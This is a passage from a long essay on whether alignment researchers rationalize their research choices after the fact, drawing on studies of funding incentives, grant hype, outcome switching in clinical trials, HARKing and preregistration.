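When neither co-author called it a tie, they disagreed 32% of the time about which of their two joint papers made the greater scientific contribution. If one paper really is better and each author independently has an 80% chance of recognizing it, they will disagree 32% of the time. If co-authors tend to make the same mistakes, each is right less than 80% of the time. Rastogi and colleagues go further and conclude that papers may have no objective order of quality. In another experiment at the same conference, two independent committees reached different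 decisions on 23% of the papers they both considered.

The survey collected predictions for only 26.7% of the possible author-paper pairs, though the papers it covered had nearly the same acceptance rate as the rest. Some authors may have exaggerated in case a reviewer saw their answers, despite assurances that none would. Others may have judged their papers correctly but underestimated how harsh or random the reviewing would be.

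Getting a paper accepted is also very different from making AI safer, but it should be easier to predict. The authors knew the past acceptance rate, and many had submitted papers before and learned the result within months. A researcher who predicts that an agenda will influence regulators has no such rate to start from and may never find out whether the prediction was right. So researchers probably don't judge their agendas much more accurately than their papers. This is an inference, because neither the survey nor the experiments described above measured how far alignment researchers overrate their own agendas.

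### When other people argue back

Mercier and Sperber think these failures result partly from testing people alone. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argue that people evolved to reason in order to persuade others and to judge what others say. That would explain why people search one-sidedly for support when they defend their own views. They can be lazy about objections because someone else will raise them, and they are much more demanding when they judge other people's arguments.

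One of their main examples is a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to say which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most choose the vowel but forget the odd number, which would break the rule if it had a vowel on the back. In Moshman and Geil's (1998) experiment, 9% of people working alone solved a puzzle of this kind, compared with 75% of groups.

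In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2016) combined this idea with the switched-photograph trick. People gave arguments for their answers to some logic problems, then assessed arguments that supposedly came from others, one of which was secretly their own. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected it, and they were more likely to do so if it supported a wrong answer. Evidently, people could find the flaw in their own argument but did so only when they thought it was someone else's.

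This is encouraging for alignment research, since people debate much of it in public. Such debates led Habryka to correct his claim about DeepMind's safety team and to narrow his disagreement with Christiano about ChatGPT.

A group can settle a logic problem because one member can prove the answer to the rest, but nobody can prove that a research agenda is worth pursuing. Without a proof, people who already lean the same way often come to hold a more extreme version of their view after discussing it. Interpretability researchers may therefore correct their estimate of the field's value more by talking to one informed skeptic than by talking to each other.

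The skeptic also has to be willing to speak, and other people have to let the criticism be heard. Ngo says that fear of criticizing powerful people was widespread among alignment researchers. While working on his history, he went back to a post by Adam Shimi, one of the few from before ChatGPT to discuss the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies. He found that he had given it a strong downvote, the most negative vote the site allows, and thinks he did so because he feared alienating OpenAI.

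## What funders, employers and promotion committees reward

Ngo feared alienating OpenAI because the company was important to his field, and he couldn't have changed its importance by reasoning more carefully. Some alignment researchers therefore blame post hoc rationalization mainly on the rewards funders and employers offer, and think those rewards have to change.

### Credit for steps not taken

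Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, argued for this view in the comments under *What just happened?*. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed why language models were bad at acting on their own and what would help, such as a scratchpad to think in. The ideas looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group published nothing about them and went on studying agents made up of other agents. Kulveit says researchers get "~zero credit for steps not taken". He thinks that if his group had pursued the ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and getting funding.

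Kulveit sees the same problem with people who are famous for their integrity. Ngo had praised Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about the risks. Kulveit points out that someone with even more foresight would never have joined OpenAI, and hardly anyone would have listened to them.

He mainly argues that rewards change what people believe. He expects people's beliefs to shift until the well-paid work seems harmless or even helpful, and calls this an "epistemic distortion field". He doesn't expect many people to knowingly help kill everyone for a lot of money. He thinks intelligence doesn't protect people from this distortion, because clever people produce cleverer justifications.

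Wentworth thought Kulveit was leaving out how bad the alternative was. Wentworth could probably earn ten times as much by making AI more capable, but he would much rather not die. After Kulveit explained further, Wentworth agreed that the description fit most people. He deals with the pull of mainstream status with a mental alarm that screams "IT'S A TRAP!" whenever he notices it. He thinks people who follow this pull mostly end up conforming, and with less power than they were promised. He thinks the alarm can in principle be taught, but he suspects people have to learn the hard way why they need it.

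Wentworth is right that people can resist these incentives, and Kulveit says he knows tens of people who can do so sensibly. That is enough for a few good research groups, but not for a whole field. The alarm also responds only to mainstream prestige, so it can miss the reward a researcher gets when her friends admire her for turning down a job at an AI company. She may not notice how their admiration affects her beliefs.

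Kulveit's evidence is mostly his own group's history. Its funding trouble may have had other causes, and he later said its funding had increased in 2026. But he is clearly right that outsiders can't see a withheld idea. One reader suggested publishing a hash of such ideas, a short code that reveals nothing about a text but lets its author prove later that they had written it. Another reader had considered this and decided it wasn't worth the effort, because showing that you had a *good* version of an idea takes a lot of writing and perhaps experiments.

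Some people do get credit for restraint. Ngo praises a researcher known as Janus for this. As Ngo understands it, Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning) more than a year before it became mainstream and didn't publicize it widely. But this praise came years later and would not have provided an income in the meantime.

### How a question about impact invites a story

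Alignment researchers have few funders to choose from. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) alone gave more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI in roughly two years from January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". He isn't neutral, since he favors other kinds of safety research, but when so much money comes from one source, people can easily mistake a funder's enthusiasm for the field's considered opinion.

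Funders also tell applicants what they want. In its 2025 call for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and explained its interest in them, and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project published an agenda of problems for applicants to work on. This guidance is useful, but it also means that a team with an existing project can find the area that fits best and borrow the funder's reason for caring about it.

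The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a report on one round of grants, includes excerpts from applications for money to work on the long-term future. Ozzie Gooen, who was building forecasting software, used the headings "Expected Impact" and "Measurement". He expected to help people set better priorities and planned to measure his progress at first by user activity and upvotes on LessWrong. The organizers of AI Safety Camp described their event, then the shortage of trained researchers, then the questionnaires they would send to participants.

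Suppose the lie-detector team has to explain in an application how its project will reduce the risk from AI. The members can hardly write that they already had the code and liked the puzzle, so they spend an afternoon thinking of benefits and write down the best three. The application contains no lies, but two years later it is a dated record of three benefits that the members may well remember as their reasons for starting.

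An early funding proposal is weaker evidence of a team's motives than it seems. If the proposal claimed a benefit before the team had any results, the team didn't invent that benefit to excuse a failure. But the team wrote the proposal to get funded, so it can't show that the benefit influenced the choice of project. Messages from before the team started looking for money would be better evidence.

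Employers invite similar stories. Anthropic's job applications have included the question "Why Anthropic?", and an applicant who mainly wants the salary has a reason to talk about safety instead. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. An employee who avoids a subject because the company might block the paper can easily come to believe that the subject was never very important.

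Applicants can sometimes be open about their personal reasons. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, told the Long-Term Future Fund that one of his goals was to motivate himself to read the papers and become a researcher. The fund's managers still recommended giving him $39,000.

### Paying for a way of working

In the same round, the fund gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a PhD student working on ways to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. For example, a system told to make paperclips would make a few thousand and stop. Turner wrote in his application that clear understanding of such problems would make good outcomes more likely, but most of the application was about the research and his thesis.

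Habryka, who wrote the explanation for the grant, thought this line of research was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment. He recommended the grant because he admired how Turner worked. Turner had read and reviewed many mathematics textbooks, started thinking independently about important problems early on, and asked for public feedback. Habryka wrote that nobody should take the grant as an endorsement of the research direction.

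Because this statement is dated, it makes some later rationalizations harder. If the research had failed, the fund could not have pretended it had always believed in the work, and Turner could have changed direction without undermining the reason for the grant. Turner then publicly asked for the reasons behind Habryka's pessimism and listed several himself, including that competing developers might skimp on safety measures that slow their systems down. It's easier to list the weaknesses of your own research when your funder has already said it doubts the direction. But Turner had been asking for criticism before he got the money, so the grant may have had little effect on his willingness to list them.

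As with ordinary funding, this grant still depended partly on confidence in the research. Habryka said he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one this large, if other researchers he trusted had not been excited about Turner's direction.

Judging people instead of projects creates other temptations. Another manager recommended three grants of $30,000 in that round, partly because he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to the recipients, one of whom had founded a company with him. Habryka recommended a grant for a man who lived in his group house, and openly described this as a complicating conflict of interest. Such a system gives applicants less reason to invent a story about impact, but more reason to move to Berkeley and make friends there. People who live elsewhere, or who make a poor impression in conversation, would lose out even if their work were better.

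Funders, like researchers, have to resist the temptation to give reasons that are easier to defend than their real ones. Habryka wrote that he could have given "more publicly defensible" arguments for some grants, but had tried to explain what really drove his decisions. If he had given the defensible arguments instead, applicants would have learned to repeat them.

### Exaggeration in other fields

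Researchers outside AI have studied what happens when scientists must promise benefits to get funded. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, Chubb and Watermeyer (2017) interviewed 50 academics in the UK and Australia about the impact statements in their grant applications. *Impact sensationalism*, their 2016 summary of the work, quotes a professor who said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." Another said they would not believe such a statement, but that it would help get the money. An Australian lecturer disagreed that this was lying and called it telling a good story about how the work might fit into the bigger picture.

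These interviews are good evidence that some academics knowingly exaggerate, though they don't show how many do. But the professor who didn't believe the statement fooled only the funder, so this wasn't rationalization.

Supporting Kulveit would require evidence that people come to believe what they are rewarded for saying. The best evidence comes from debating. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international competitions whose organizers randomly assigned experienced debaters to a side. The debaters became more confident in their side and more inclined to believe facts that favored it. The effect persisted after they had heard the other side's arguments for an hour, and when the payment for accurate answers was ten times larger. It was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but the debaters argued only briefly for an assigned side, whereas a researcher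 may argue for one she chose in every application for ten years.

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined 901,717 abstracts of projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They identified 139 adjectives that applicants often used to promote their work, such as "groundbreaking" and "transformative". The share of abstracts containing at least one of these adjectives rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. Words claiming novelty became about three times as common, while words claiming importance became only 50% more common.

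The NIH may be responsible for some of this. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, published later the same year by the same three researchers, reports that all but one of the 139 adjectives also appeared in the NIH's own calls for proposals. For 55 of them, use in the calls and in the applications rose or fell together over the years. Two things that both rise for decades often correlate without either causing the other, and the researchers didn't match individual calls to the applications that answered them. Still, an applicant who reads that the NIH wants "impactful" research has good reason to use the word.

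Because the abstracts all came from successful applications, they can't show whether such language helps. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, had the full text of both accepted and rejected proposals. Their largest sample was 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder that accepted 16.8% of them. A proposal in which 1% of the words were promotional had an estimated 14.8% chance of success. At 2%, which is about 29 more promotional words in a proposal of average length, the estimated odds were 46% higher, giving a chance of about 20%. The researchers found a similar pattern in a smaller sample of one university's applications to the NIH and the US National Science Foundation.

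Adding 29 adjectives wouldn't necessarily gain an applicant five percentage points. Peng and colleagues controlled for applicants' publication records, past grants and many other factors, but confident or talented scientists may simply use more promotional language. Proposals with more of this language also cited more unusual combinations of earlier work, a common measure of novelty, so applicants who called their ideas new were somewhat more likely to have new ideas. But the foundation wasn't more likely to fund proposals that scored higher on this measure. If the language helped applicants, it probably wasn't just by drawing reviewers' attention to that kind of novelty.

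None of these studies looked at alignment research. They found that promotional words have become more common and are associated with funding, and that some academics admit to exaggerating. The inference that alignment researchers also exaggerate, or come to believe their exaggerations, seems reasonable, since alignment funders care about impact even more than the NIH does, and applicants know it. But many alignment funders know the field well, and some early researchers gave up better-paid work when alignment had little prestige. Habryka gave this as a reason to trust MIRI's core staff, who had worked on the problem "while all the incentives pulled in other directions."

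### Promising impact and proving it

The UK has asked academics about impact both before and after they do the research. For about a decade, its research councils required most applicants to submit a Pathways to Impact statement describing who might benefit from the work and how. Applicants who saw no route to impact could explain why instead, but the guidance said this should be rare. Chubb and Watermeyer found that academics in theoretical subjects, whom one might expect to use this exception, were the most uncomfortable. Applicants who used it had to trust that reviewers wouldn't hold it against them, and the academics in the study disagreed about whether impact statements affected funding decisions.

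Chubb, Watermeyer and Wakeling (2017) argue in *Fear and loathing in the academy?* that attitudes to the requirement varied more than stories of academics under siege suggest. A hearse arrived outside one research council's offices to symbolise the death of science, according to Social Science Space's *Higher Education Reform*, but other researchers welcomed the chance to make their work more visible.

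UK Research and Innovation, the body that now oversees the councils, dropped the separate statement in March 2020. It said that impact had become a core consideration throughout the application, and the government presented the change as a cut in bureaucracy. UKRI did not say that applicants had been making things up. Applicants still had good reason to promise benefits, since impact remained a consideration.

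The national assessment of university research instead rewards benefits that have already happened. Since 2014, universities have submitted case studies of these benefits, which panels grade. The grades counted for 20% of the result in 2014 and 25% in 2021, and they affect how much public money a university gets. This should suit defenders of research with unexpected uses, because researchers don't have to show that anyone planned the benefit and so have no reason to pretend that a benefit discovered later was the original purpose.

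Rewarding impact gives researchers a reason to claim too much of the credit for it. In *Reconceptualising the rise of impact in academia*, Pearce and Evans review earlier work and note that it is hard to trace a benefit back to one project. They also report that academics felt discouraged from writing systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, because these seemed less likely to count as having impact. In *Writing Impact Case Studies*, Reichard, Reed and colleagues (2020) compared high- and low-scoring case studies from 2014. The high-scoring ones described larger and more specific benefits, as they should. They also tended to simplify how the research had caused those benefits and to express less uncertainty than academics usually do.

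Many British universities now consider impact when they promote staff, and grants matter for promotion almost everywhere. US scientists call the NIH's standard research grant the "tenure award", according to Peng and colleagues. An Australian professor told Chubb and Watermeyer that any academic who had never embellished an application would be in trouble with the head of department. In a department like that, honesty can harm an academic's career even if no funder asks for a lie.

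### Whether funders can allow for exaggeration

Funders may know all this and allow for it. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, said in reply to Chubb and Watermeyer that only a small number of proposals went too far, and that expert reviewers have a sharp sense of what is plausible. Alignment funders also doubt some of the claims they read. Habryka recommended less than half of the $150,000 requested by the forecasting platform Metaculus, because he wasn't confident enough in the plan. He also said he wasn't sure he had seen significant benefits from earlier AI Safety Camps, though he still recommended $25,000 for the next one.

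Exaggeration misleads funders when some applicants exaggerate more than others. If every applicant exaggerated by 30%, a funder could divide every estimate by 1.3 and recover the true values. But suppose an honest team has a project worth 10 units and claims 10, while another team has a project worth 8 and claims 12.8. A funder who knows only that the average exaggeration is 30% will value the first project at 7.7 and the second at 9.8, and will fund the worse one. After losing the funding this way, the honest team will probably claim more next time.

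An experienced funder can judge claims better by learning which teams exaggerate, much as a bank learns from repayments which borrowers to trust. A funder who pays for a lie detector can test it and use the result to judge the team's next technical promise. Many indirect claims are never tested, so the funder can't learn from them which teams exaggerate.

Even less is known about how assessors judge such claims than about how applicants write them. Watermeyer (2020) interviewed members of the British panels because little research existed on how they judged impact. The results on promotional language and high-scoring case studies suggest that assessors don't fully discount a confident style, though the confident writers may also have had better work to describe.

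Even if funders discounted exaggerated claims perfectly, they would correct only the funding decision. If Kulveit is right, the applicants' own beliefs would be as distorted as before, and so would what they tell students and colleagues. Exaggeration does seem to spread beyond the application. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (2023), by Millar, Batalo and Budgell, examined almost 2.4 million abstracts of papers from NIH-funded research. It found that 133 of the same 139 adjectives had become more common since 1985, and that the trends matched those in the grant applications. The researchers think this is partly because scientists reuse the sales language of their applications in their papers. People who never saw the application, including students choosing a field, then read that language without discounting it as a funder would.

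## What medicine and psychology found when they compared plans with reports

Finding out whether researchers have changed their reasons requires a record of what they originally planned, which a count of promotional words can't provide. Medical researchers usually have to write down what a trial will measure before they enroll the first patient. Some psychologists now preregister their experiments, which means filing a dated record of the hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before anyone knows the results. Alignment teams seldom file anything similar, so the best measurements of how often researchers quietly change their claims come from medicine and psychology.

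### One trial with twenty outcomes

Suppose researchers test a new painkiller on 200 people with back pain, giving half of them a placebo. In their protocol, the detailed plan of the trial, they write that they will judge the drug by its primary outcome, how much pain people are in after 12 weeks. They will also record 19 secondary outcomes, such as sleep, mood and days off work. After 12 weeks the two groups are in equal pain, but the people on the drug are sleeping better. The researchers publish a paper saying that the drug improves sleep, and leave out the pain result.

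This is outcome switching, or reporting different outcomes from those in the plan without saying so. The sleep data may be accurate, but readers can't tell how many chances the researchers had to find something. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if a useless drug would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the drug does nothing and the 20 outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

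The risk in such a trial would be lower. Half of the false positives would favor the placebo, so the chance of at least one in the drug's favor would be about 40%. The outcomes also aren't independent, since people in less pain tend to sleep better. If they formed four groups of outcomes that always moved together, the chance of any false positive would be about 19%. But someone reading a paper about sleep would assume it was 5%.

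The researchers could have avoided the problem by writing that they had planned to judge the drug on pain, found no effect, and then noticed a difference in sleep. Readers would then have known to wait for a second trial. CONSORT, a set of trial-reporting guidelines endorsed by hundreds of journals, lets researchers change the outcomes they judge a treatment on if they declare and explain the change. Revising a theory of impact honestly requires much the same disclosure.

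### What Danish researchers had planned

Until the early 2000s, people suspected that outcome switching was common but had little evidence beyond individual cases. For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) searched the paper files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg. They found the protocols of 102 trials that the committees had approved in 1994 and 1995 and that were later published in journals.

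In 51 of the 82 trials that named a primary outcome (62%), the primary outcomes in the published paper did not match those in the protocol. Researchers had demoted a primary outcome in 26 trials and left one out in 20. In 11, the paper had a primary outcome that the protocol didn't mention. Researchers could have changed their plans openly by sending the committee an amendment, but they had formally amended a primary outcome in only two trials. Chan and colleagues used the amended protocol wherever there was one.

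Papers also reported statistically significant results more fully than nonsignificant ones. For benefits, the odds that a paper gave full data were 2.4 times higher if the result was significant. For example, a paper that gave full data on half of its nonsignificant outcomes would do so for about 71% of its significant ones. For harms, the odds were 4.7 times higher. These estimates are rough, because the one for benefits had to leave out about half of the trials and the one for harms used only 18.

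Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, though all of them had left some out. Some may have lied, but many had probably forgotten, since their plans were about eight years old. A funder who asks a team whether its purpose has changed should therefore give little weight to a sincere "no".

When the researchers saw a list of their missing outcomes, only 24 explained the omissions. The most common reasons for leaving out a measure of benefit were that the result wasn't significant, that the journal lacked space, and that the outcome wasn't clinically important. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* reports the same three reasons from another survey of authors. The last reason is less convincing because the researchers had thought the outcome important enough to include in their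 plans.

Chan, Krleža-Jerić and colleagues (2004), in *Outcome reporting bias in randomized trials*, found the same bias in Canadian trials as in the Danish ones, even though the Canadian trials had passed strict review to get government money. In comparisons of plans with reports, between 40% and 62% of trials had changed, added or dropped a primary outcome, according to a review cited in *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials*.

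### Fifty-eight letters to the editor

By 2015, laws in the United States and elsewhere required researchers to register trials and their planned outcomes in public databases before starting. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether this had solved the problem. They compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the protocol or registry entry from before each trial began. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the trial's researchers had declared the change.

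Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial, without declaring them as new. They declared only about one new outcome in seven.

A few missing secondary outcomes were enough for a paper to be counted among the 58, and the team did not judge whether the changes made the treatment look better. The count therefore doesn't show that 58 papers misled their readers about whether a treatment worked. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that outcome switching favored significant results in about half of the trials where researchers had examined its effect.

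The team wrote a letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

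The *New England Journal of Medicine* had the best record on primary outcomes but still rejected every letter. It said that it didn't have space for all the planned outcomes, although its papers each included about three unplanned ones. It also said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but this took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial. For one trial, the journal's editors insisted that a missing result was in the paper because they had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

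The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that planning outcomes in advance is important but "not an altar at which to worship". They were right that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor choice, but the guidelines already allow for this. The COMPare team had itself added two outcomes after writing its protocol, and said so in its paper.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyzed the researchers' replies in a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*. Twenty teams answered the 23 published letters, and nearly all made claims that were inaccurate or contradicted the guidelines. The letters contained no claims about motives, but some researchers replied that they hadn't meant to manipulate anything. Others replied that the main result was unaffected, or that trials are hard work, including one team that said its 13 authors and 44 collaborators had spent almost a decade on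 theirs.

That team, which had tested drugs for high blood pressure, also had a better defense. It said it had listed its outcomes before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which drug. Researchers can't choose an outcome to fit a result they haven't seen, so a change before unblinding is much less worrying than one made afterwards, although the guidelines require them to declare both. But the team had several conflicting lists on file from the same year, so readers couldn't tell which one was the plan.

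### Keeping the outcome and changing the story

Researchers can also report the planned outcome correctly and still make a failure sound like a success. Boutron, Dutton and colleagues called this spin in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010). They defined it as reporting that, whatever the motive, highlights a benefit the main result doesn't support or distracts readers from that result. They examined 72 trials whose primary outcome was not significant, and found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts and in 18% of the titles.

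Later studies found similar rates in other branches of medicine. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* reports spin in 31 of 59 trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found it in the abstracts of 44 out of 78 such trials of acupuncture. In one of these, people with chronic pain did no better with real acupuncture than with sham acupuncture, but the researchers concluded that doctors seemed to underestimate how well acupuncture works.

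These studies looked only at disappointing trials, so they can't show whether the spin was related to the disappointing results. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* compares unsuccessful and successful trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. Spin appeared in the reports of 14 of the 22 trials that missed their primary endpoint and 9 of the 46 that met it. The gap remained after adjustment for factors such as funding and the journal's standing. This fits the critics' suspicion that researchers are most inclined to find other merits in a project when it has just failed.

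A related habit in psychology is presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as if it had come first. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Suppose psychologists expect that watching a sad film will make people give less to charity. They find that it makes no difference overall, but that the women who watched it gave more. They then write an introduction explaining why sadness should make women generous, and report that the experiment confirmed this. One harm Kerr pointed out is that other researchers never hear about the idea that failed.

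HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) is the closest counterpart to what critics accuse alignment researchers of, because it changes the stated reason for the research and not just the published results. It is also hard to detect, since the published hypothesis looks like a successful prediction.

The political scientists Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits compared published psychology papers with the original questionnaires, kept by a US program that runs survey experiments for researchers. About 40% of the studies didn't fully report their experimental conditions, and about 70% left out some of the outcomes. The reported effects were about twice as large as the unreported ones and about three times as likely to be statistically significant.

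A questionnaire shows what researchers measured, though, not what they expected to find, and some researchers may have included questions for a different paper. So although the comparison is good evidence that researchers select their results, it can't show how often they then invented a hypothesis to fit them.

### Heart trials before and after registration

If writing down a plan prevents this kind of selection, positive results should become less common once researchers have to do it. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance of publication, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published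 from 2000 onwards had been registered, and only two (8%) showed a benefit.

Twelve of those 25 trials showed a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, they could have claimed success in nearly half of the trials, not far below the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the change, and they name several other things that changed at about the same time. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so new treatments had less room to help. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas researchers had started most of the earlier ones on their own initiative.

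Roughly half of the earlier trials judged a treatment by something like blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which is easier to improve than the number of heart attacks or deaths. Only four of the later trials did. This change doesn't explain the drop, because success also became rarer among the trials that counted events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, about seven of 14 such trials succeeded before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards.

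The dates are a bigger problem for the idea that registration made the difference. Twelve of the 25 later trials were first funded before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry, so they can't have been registered there before they started. Registering late can still stop researchers from choosing an outcome to fit the results, but only if they register before seeing them, and Kaplan and Irvin recorded only whether trials were registered before publication.

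Two other findings suggest that registration on its own has a smaller effect. In the acupuncture study, abstracts contained spin in 48% of the disappointing trials registered before they started and 65% of those never registered. With only about 26 trials in each group, chance could easily produce a difference this large. The COMPare team found most of its discrepancies in trials from 2015, when registration had been standard for years.

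Even when researchers keep to their planned outcomes, they can depart from the planned analysis. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* summarizes a 2008 study by Chan and others, who found that in 25 of 42 trials, researchers had analyzed the primary outcome differently from the protocol without acknowledging it. In 39 of 49 trials, they had handled missing data differently from the protocol, again without acknowledging it. Some of these changes may have been improvements. But how researchers handle patients who dropped out can decide whether a result is significant, and readers can't take a change into account if they don't know about it.

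### Papers accepted before the results exist

Registered reports are a stricter form of preregistration. Researchers send a journal their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow it. The researchers then have much less to gain from a positive result, and the reviewers know the plan.

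*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers, looking at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is implausible on its own. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. If every hypothesis in a field were true and every study had 80% power, only 80% of the studies would succeed. Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, notes that psychology has long been notorious for low power, so its journals can't be publishing a fair sample of what researchers find.

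But the gap between 96% and 44% may arise partly or entirely because journals reject negative results or researchers don't submit them, rather than because researchers change their hypotheses. Suppose 44% of all studies succeed, every success is published, and nobody alters a hypothesis. Journals would still contain 96% positive results if only about one negative result in 30 were published. Registered reports prevent both selective publication and altered hypotheses, so comparing them with ordinary papers can't show how much each contributes to the gap.

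Researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they doubt. Many registered reports are replications, which repeat an earlier study, often because somebody doesn't trust it. According to the preprint of *An excess of positive results*, leaving out direct replications raised the rate of positive results in registered reports only to 50%. This removes one difference between the two groups, but researchers who volunteer for such a strict format may also be more careful than average, or study riskier questions.

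### A retracted paper about rigor

In 2024 a journal retracted a paper that had recommended preregistration. One reason was that the paper made false claims about its own preregistration. The paper, *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024), had reported that new findings held up very well when laboratories used large samples, preregistered their studies and were open about their methods. The claim was attractive because many published findings don't hold up. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers repeated the tests behind 274 published claims and got a significant result in the original direction for only 55%.

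Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024) looked up the project's original plan in a public archive. *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* reported that the project had set out to test whether the act of studying an effect makes it shrink, and had found no support for this idea. The project's published paper left most of that result to its supplement and focused instead on how well the findings replicated. It said the researchers had preregistered the measures used for this, but they had not.

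The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, investigated for more than seven months before retracting the paper. Its notice mentioned misstated hypotheses, missing preregistration for the analyses behind the title's claim, and outcomes chosen by people who already knew the data. One reviewer in the investigation was a computer scientist who posts under her first name on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, says she also searched for the preregistrations that the paper claimed existed for the project's pilot studies, and found only a handful. Before the paper was published, reviewers had pointed out that it lacked detail about the pilots.

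The case closely resembles the charge against some alignment researchers. A project failed at its original purpose, its authors wrote it up as a success at something else, and the paper said that this had been the plan. The documents can't show whether the authors had come to believe this account, and some of the 17 may never have checked it. One of them ran the Center for Open Science, which campaigns for preregistration, so knowing about the danger evidently wasn't enough to avoid it.

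In the comments under Jessica's post, Gelman observed that many published papers have similar faults and that journals almost never retract them. This paper got unusual scrutiny because of its subject. Another reader was uncomfortable that the journal had known about several of the problems when it accepted the paper. Both comments are fair, and they suggest that filing a plan does little good until somebody has a reason to read it.

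Preregistration still helped here because it let two outsiders prove that the authors had changed their story, even though it didn't prevent the change. By contrast, when Habryka and Christiano disagreed about what Christiano had once expected from RLHF, they had only their memories of old conversations to rely on.

### From trial outcomes to impact

Competent medical researchers often made undeclared changes, even when a public record could expose them, and then denied or defended those changes. Alignment researchers have fewer such records to expose them, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more careful. But the 62% from Copenhagen and COMPare's 87% do not transfer to alignment projects, because those figures depend on how many outcomes a trial lists and on what the investigators count as a change.

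A trial also measures its outcomes on a schedule. The researchers testing the painkiller have to ask every patient about pain after 12 weeks, and can't wait for a week when the drug happens to look good. CONSORT treats the same measurement at two different times as two outcomes. The researchers in one trial in COMPare's sample hadn't said in advance when they would measure symptoms of depression and anxiety, and this alone accounted for 21 unplanned outcomes.

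A team that hopes to influence regulation usually doesn't name a date or country. If nothing has happened after three years, it can say that laws take time, and if a law passes somewhere in the seventh year, it can claim some of the credit. It has unlimited chances to succeed, so nobody can calculate an equivalent of the 64%. The effect may also be spread over hundreds of people who each changed their minds slightly and don't remember why.

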